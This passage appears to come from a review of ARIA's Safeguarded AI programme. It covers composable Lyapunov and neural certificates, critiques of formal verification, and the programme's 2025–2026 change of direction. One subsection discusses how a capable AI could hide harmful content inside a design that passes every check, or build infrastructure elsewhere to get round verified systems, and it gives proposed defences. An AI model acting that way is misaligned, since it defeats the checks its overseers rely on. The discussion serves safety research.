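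It is hard to find a suitable φ for a large system. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, worked out when engineers can add up the functions for the parts. Each part comes with an assumption α, which measures its inputs, and a guarantee γ, which measures its outputs and is never larger than φ. The wiring between the parts needs a certificate too, with two conditions:

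- The assumption for the whole system, plus an allowance called the slack, must be at least the sum of the parts' assumptions. The slack is a function of the parts' combined guarantees.
- The parts' combined guarantees must be at least the guarantee for the whole.

Their theorem is that certified parts joined by certified wiring form a certified system. The slacks add up, and each reduces the decay that keeps the system stable. To prove stability, the system's assumption must depend only on its outside input, and the total slack λ must be small enough that φ − λ(φ) still rises from zero without limit as φ grows.

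Here is an invented case with two parts. Let x be how far a heater is from its set temperature and y how far a tank is from its set pressure, in suitable units. A disturbance a affects the heater, and the heater affects the tank:

x′ = −x + a, y′ = −y + x/2

Take x² as the function for the heater and y² for the tank. A little algebra gives:

(x²)′ ≤ a² − x², (y²)′ ≤ x²/4 − y²

The tank's assumption is x²/4, and the heater guarantees x², so a slack of one quarter of the total covers it. Writing Φ for x² + y²:

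Φ′ ≤ a² − Φ + Φ/4 = a² − ¾Φ

Three quarters of the decay remains, so the combined system is stable. If the disturbance never exceeds 0.3 and Φ starts at or below 0.12, it stays there, and the pressure never strays more than about 0.35 from its set value. (Capucci and Myers have what looks like a misprint in their own two-part example. The slack has to cover the second part's assumption, not the first's.)

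If the heater affects the tank four times as strongly, so that y′ = −y + 2x, the tank's assumption becomes 4x², the slack becomes 4Φ, and the proof fails, although the system is still stable. The proof works again if the engineer uses y²/8 for the tank, because the slack then falls to Φ/2. The theorem can be used to check whether two certificates fit together, but a person or an AI still has to find a pair that fits.

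Engineers already knew that stable systems joined in a chain stay stable. The categorical treatment adds a single account of composition that covers discrete machines as well as differential equations. It also adds a rule that a certificate for a simplified model carries over to a detailed model if the detailed one maps onto it in the right way. Dalrymple wanted a double category to handle both composition and this transfer between models, and the paper is the clearest evidence so far that the mathematics can do so for a kind of certificate that engineers use. Capucci and Myers each acknowledge an ARIA grant. Their Lyapunov results contain no probabilities, and they leave practical implementation to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the method saves effort on a real system with hundreds of parts.

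### Neural networks as certificates

Giacobbe's group took a more experimental route. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, used small neural networks to prove that computer hardware designs meet their specifications. One of their examples is a memory buffer that must keep becoming full and keep becoming empty, for ever. The method has four steps:

1. Software translates the opposite of the specification into an automaton, a small machine that watches the circuit for violations. A violation would make it pass through certain marked states infinitely often.
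2. A simulator runs the circuit and the automaton together from random starting points. The researchers train a network on these runs to output a number that falls whenever the automaton leaves a marked state and otherwise never rises.
3. A solver looks for any single step that breaks this rule, among all the steps the circuit could take and not only the sampled ones.
4. If the solver finds one, the researchers add it to the training data and train again. If none exists, the proof is complete, because the circuit has finitely many states and the number can't keep falling for ever.

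In the buffer example, one of the network's outputs counts down from 14 to 1 between one full buffer and the next. The researchers round the network to whole-number arithmetic, and the solver checks that exact version. Nobody has to trust the training, so this is a small working example of Dalrymple's idea that an untrusted learner can find a certificate for a trusted program to check.

The researchers tested the method on 194 tasks made from ten hardware designs, with a limit of five hours per task. It solved 180. Of two commercial tools, one solved 156 and the other solved none. The academic tools nuXmv and ABC solved 117 and 57. The method's lead over the better commercial tool comes entirely from three designs, which supplied almost half the tasks. They tied on four designs, and the commercial tool did better on the remaining three. On one of these, a VGA display controller, the commercial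 tool solved all ten tasks and the neural method solved none because training got stuck. Checking took longer than training on 97 per cent of tasks, so the solver is likely to be the bottleneck for larger designs.

These are the strongest experimental results among the three lines of work, and they do not rely on category theory. ARIA partly funded this research. It also avoids the hardest part of Dalrymple's plan, building a world model, because a digital circuit already has an exact description.

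The first paper proved only liveness, meaning that something desirable keeps happening. In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues extended the approach to safety, meaning that something bad never happens. A safety proof needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every step and rules out the bad states.

Bounding a probability requires another kind of certificate, a supermartingale, which is a quantity whose expected next value is never more than its current value. If such a quantity is never negative, starts at 0.001 and is at least 1 whenever the tank bursts, then the probability that the tank ever bursts is at most 0.001. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, extended this reasoning to every specification in linear temporal logic, the language Giacobbe's group had used for hardware.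 Their prototype searches for a certificate and a controller together, both polynomials, and found upper and lower probability bounds for several systems with infinitely many states. This work comes closest to the bounds on harm in the original thesis. Capucci and Myers thank Giacobbe and Roy and hope to make such certificates compositional next, so the categorical and verification groups had at least begun to use each other's work.

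### The reference definition and the software

In August 2026, a month before the second phase was due to end, ARIA still described the dissertation-length definition of the languages as "the intended output". ARIA has not publicly named the lead author, and no published version is known. The separate papers do not replace it, because none defines a language in which one team could write an epidemic model with credal sets, another could write a grid model in differential equations, and a third could write a certificate covering both.

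ARIA began commissioning software before it had the definition. In February 2025 it offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for TA1.2 Backend, which would implement the theory, and TA1.3 Human-computer interface. That is more than two and a half times the planned cost of the theory. Work was to start in June 2025, and the backend teams' first task was to draw up detailed requirements with the theory researchers. After 12 months ARIA would decide whether each team should continue, and it would judge the backend teams on how well they had defined those requirements.

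In the call, ARIA asked for version control, software to check that models and specifications are well formed, and proof checkers for several formats, including Lean, neural barrier certificates and branch-and-bound certificates. It also wanted fast implementations of operations on double categories, such as double colimits, which glue structures together along shared parts. Only these operations directly require category theory. Most of the proof formats already existed, so the backend could be useful even if the unified language was never completed. In 2026 ARIA reported that work on the tools was continuing as planned, but it has not published the outcome of the 12-month review, and no finished backend is publicly known.

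The closest thing to public software in the same mathematical tradition is CatColab, an online tool from the Topos Institute, the research group Myers belongs to. Users work together to build models as diagrams, such as stock-and-flow diagrams, and the tool uses double categories to define what each kind of diagram means. It can simulate some of these models, but there is no public evidence that it can check the kind of proof certificate Dalrymple wanted.

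## Criticism, the 2025 change of direction and the renewed commitment

Most public criticism of the programme has concerned proof itself, and very little of it has concerned category theory.

### Incomplete models of the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that a proof covers only symbols and rules, and that nobody has a usable set of rules for the physical world. One of his examples was the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the onboard software had no internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk on Mars missions. Another example was DNA. Dickson thought that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022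 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell.

Nora Ammann, then the programme's Technical Specialist, answered the critics in early 2025 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argued that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 degrees or 49. Researchers call a model a sound overapproximation if it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. For the virus, she proposed checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, it could not infect anyone, and nobody would need to simulate a human body. She accepted that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

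Her reply deals with Dickson's point about precision, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know that a model allows everything the world can do. That has to be tested by experiment, not by a proof checker. The virus test also covers only one route to harm, and Dickson had mentioned another, inserting a sequence directly into human DNA. In the comments on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggested a simpler approach in which a safety board lists the permitted sequences and the proof shows only that the synthesis machine cannot make any others. This is much more achievable because people assess the biology and the proof covers only access to the machine.

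Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, objected that a world model just moves the problem. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said he would rather researchers spent the time listing specific threats and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem. Ammann answered that every approach to AI safety involves assumptions about the world, and that in hers they are at least written down where others can inspect them.

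Dalrymple gave a fuller defence of world models in July 2026, in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He argued that the best scientific theories are short, which means that many thousands of scientists with AI assistance could audit a model built from them, even if the proofs that used it were too complicated for anyone to follow. The model would only have to support proofs of claims such as "the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent", not forecast the weather. A neural network could propose a solution to a difficult equation, and a program could check how closely the solution satisfies it.

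That check needs more care than he suggested. Take the equation x′ = 10x, and suppose a proposed solution starts at the right value and satisfies the equation to within 0.001 at every moment. After one unit of time it can still be wrong by:

0.001 × (e¹⁰ − 1)/10 ≈ 2.2

The equation magnifies small errors, so a certificate must also bound how fast those errors grow. In a chaotic system, that bound soon becomes useless. Ammann had already excluded such systems, writing that the approach suits fields with solid science and little chaos.

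Another difficulty is connecting models at different levels of description. In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro argued that known physics already covers everything in ordinary experience. Another commenter replied that scientists choose different approximations for each application, and that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure. This is awkward for a programme whose main idea is to combine models, because category theory can describe how a chemical model connects to an engineering one, but only measurements can show that the connection is right.

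### Specifications and hidden messages

Dickson also accused advocates of promising failure rates of 0 per cent. Martinez Suñe correctly replied that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows a specification to set a limit on the probability of harm. But Dickson had taken the promise from a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Omohundro, which made much stronger claims.

A commenter on Dickson's post raised a harder problem. A program can carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions, but it is unclear how anyone could specify that it will never send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. The checker would need a model of every system the program might touch. The example is powerful because it involves only software, which is the easiest thing to model exactly.

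Ammann proposed specifying which states are dangerous in one particular setting rather than defining harm in general. That could work for a factory or a power grid, but it doesn't help much with the database server. Omohundro proposed verifying the infrastructure under attack, so that it has no such bug to trigger. The programme moved in this direction a year later. Another commenter pointed out that this protection would be partial, because a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere.

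Young objected in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving NP-complete problems, but a program can quickly check a proposed solution, and Dalrymple's design depends on that difference. The result is therefore more a reason to worry about how long finding a certificate might take than a reason to distrust one that has been found.

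Critics also worried that a very capable AI could hide something harmful inside a design that passes every check. Ammann proposed requiring a proof that only one solution meets the specification. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. Dalrymple later described how this might work for a face mask. The specification would set the cost, weight and filtering efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tie-breakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until a single design was best. A commenter on Ammann's post had asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet such a condition. Dalrymple guessed in 2026 that it was 5 to 12 per cent of GDP.

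Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates used closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach was feasible, but the most dangerous AI to argue that it was important. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Someone replied that this was unfair less than a year after the paper came out. The reply was reasonable in early 2025, but in July 2026 Dalrymple acknowledged that there was still no world-modelling tool for people to try.

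### Reactions to category theory

Baez (2025), the best-known outsider to have written about the choice of mathematics, reported in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* that 50 category theorists and software engineers on the programme were meeting in Bristol that August. He guessed that the programme used category theory because software built on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. He had decided not to join, and was watching with "profoundly mixed emotions".

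His reservations were ethical. He was glad that ARIA was paying category theorists to work on safety rather than on making AI more powerful, but he pointed out that they could also stay out of AI altogether. He isn't entirely independent of the programme, since his work on joining open systems, which his group uses to model epidemics, helped inspire the double-categorical theory that Myers is developing for ARIA.

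Other outsiders raised similar concerns in the discussion under an earlier post by Baez. The mathematician Tom Leinster said he was suspicious of ARIA because of its management jargon and its apparent links to the military and intelligence world. Julian Rohrhuber compared category theorists in AI to the nuclear physicists of the 1950s and urged them to think about where their work might lead.

The replies came from people paid by the programme. David Corfield wrote that he had enjoyed working with so many like-minded people and had seen nothing troubling. Matteo Capucci defended the work as "next-gen control theory" that could help to balance electricity grids. He said much of it combined existing things, such as model checking and probabilistic languages, and the innovation was mostly in "doing all of it at once". This claim is more modest than Dalrymple's comparison with the invention of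 relational databases, and probably more accurate.

Nobody in either discussion compared category theory with a rival such as probabilistic programming. One reason may be that few people qualified to judge the choice are independent of the programme. In March 2026, Baez wrote in a reply to Moby-Dick (2026) that most people working on both AI safety and category theory were involved in the programme. The exchange was in *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, a thread on a forum for category theorists.

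Baez had also cited Symbolica, an AI start-up, as a warning. An investor put $30 million into the company after its researchers proposed an approach based on category theory, and it hired several category theorists. The founder was never fully convinced and eventually fired some of them. ARIA's commitment had likewise begun with the conviction of one person, Dalrymple, who was about to leave his job there.

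### The decision of November 2025

For the second phase of the TA2 Machine Learning area, Dalrymple had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation that would train AI for the programme's workflow. In the first phase, ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

On 28 November 2025 ARIA announced that it had stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. According to Dalrymple's account in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities that the new team was supposed to develop.

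Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no winner. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. ARIA moved the £18 million, more than three times what it had planned to spend on the theory, to the TA1 tooling work.

The forecast about proof-writing was accurate. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, its model Claude has since written a complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a general-purpose proof language. A specialised team with £18 million would have struggled to match that pace.

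But the cancelled area was also meant to produce the certified controller that would outperform uncertified ones in simulation. Better general-purpose models make such a controller easier to build, but ARIA no longer has a team whose main task is to build one.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, and AI is making sophisticated attacks on these systems easier. An American defence research programme called HACMS had set a good precedent a decade earlier by showing that verified software could resist skilled attackers, in tests that included a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the toolkit's problems,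 because a proof has to cover every case and is harder to cheat on than a set of tests.

A few months later ARIA turned its applications work towards cybersecurity as well. It cancelled the planned second round of funding for physical systems but let existing projects finish, and it left the theory researchers' contracts unchanged. It said that rapid progress had disproved the assumption that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available.

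### A new director and a founder who changed his mind

Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as Programme Director in spring 2026, and Dalrymple, who had served for almost three years, became Technical Advisor. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), published on 30 April, describes the handover as recent and presents it as normal for an agency that usually appoints directors for three years.

His views had also changed. In January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he cut his estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. That month, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue with an interviewer called Vals, he said that current models had absorbed enough of human thought about goodness that further self-improvement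 would probably make them better. He added that he still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. In April he started his own alignment initiative.

By July he had also given up his original plan's political premise that governments and companies would agree to use powerful AI only through something like a gatekeeper. He cited reports of a large Chinese effort to make advanced chips without Western equipment, which he thought had removed the incentive for a general slowdown. He now expected many well-aligned AI systems and some rogue ones. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the well-aligned systems could unite against the rogues, "but only if they can actually prove things to each other".

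This gives formal proof a new purpose, but the argument for it is weaker than the old one. The gatekeeper was attractive because nobody had to trust the AI. A coalition of good AIs works only if most of them really are good, and proofs about firewalls or power grids can't establish that.

### The thesis of May 2026

Ammann set out the revised programme in May 2026. It differs from the original in almost everything except the mathematics.

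| | 2024 plan | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers | A society that can better withstand attacks and failures |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a dedicated team | General-purpose models, with the £18 million going to tools |
| First applications | Physical operations such as power grids | Security-critical software |
| Main users of the tools | Human experts with AI assistants | Fleets of AI agents, with people auditing the specifications |
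| Mathematics | A meta-ontology, with category theory as the main candidate | A meta-ontology built on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" |

Safeguarded AI's commitment to category theory survived a change of mind by the programme's leadership, unlike Symbolica's. Ammann kept the demand for models with infinite state spaces and for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, as well as the comparison with Codd's relational databases. Her argument that so many modelling languages are all diagrams depends on her description of a diagram as a collection of objects related under specific rules. This description fits almost any formal language, which makes it plausible that one framework could hold them all, but gives little reason to expect that the framework would make proofs easier to find or models easier to join.

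Ammann's plans for the software depend less on category theory, which she listed as one of five traditions to build on, alongside distributed databases, version control, proof assistants and compilers. In the thesis, she also took some of the critics' points seriously, writing that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. Dickson had asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them was the one described in a proof. Ammann had suggested cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware in 2025, and in 2026 she listed the question among the problems that still needed research.

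The programme's current call for proposals is for teams to build important software components with machine-checked security proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks each finished system. This work does not require credal sets or epidemic models. The programme ends in late 2027.

### Software proofs and the categorical bet

Recent work elsewhere shows how far general-purpose proof tools can go. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic, and combines algebra, geometry and number theory in one language. In a software project described in Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated 97 per cent of 1,276 textbook statements between two general-purpose proof languages, Rocq and Lean, and proved those translations correct.

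These results support the view that the programme could manage without a new categorical language. Lean already has a large community, with more than 250,000 installations and more than 270,000 formalised theorems by June (Lean, 2026). Researchers can define differential equations, probability distributions and category theory itself in such a system when they need them. AI can take over the tedious work in Lean, just as Dalrymple hoped it would in a categorical language. Even Kolm, the proof database the programme has begun to build, will accept proofs that Lean has checked.

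The opposite view is that mathematics and software are special cases. A program's code determines exactly what the program will do, barring faults in the system that runs it. Proving that a C program will never write past the end of its allocated memory, for example, requires no probabilities and no model of how an epidemic affects electricity demand. The translation project's software could also generate each specification automatically from the original code, whereas a power grid has no source code from which to generate one.

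Even software proofs have gaps of the kind Dickson described. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer reports running many test inputs through a verified version of zlib, a common compression library, and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime. The verified program ran on this supporting software, which the proof assumed was correct. Such gaps are likely to be much larger in a model of a factory or an epidemic.

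The progress with Lean therefore weakens the case for category theory in the programme's current work much more than in its original work. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs long before it helped with models and specifications, and so far he has been largely right. If a categorical language has an advantage, it should appear when separate teams have to combine uncertain models of physical systems. One ARIA-funded team has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Building such models in both a categorical language and an existing one would be a fair test, but ARIA has cancelled the funding round meant to take physical applications further.
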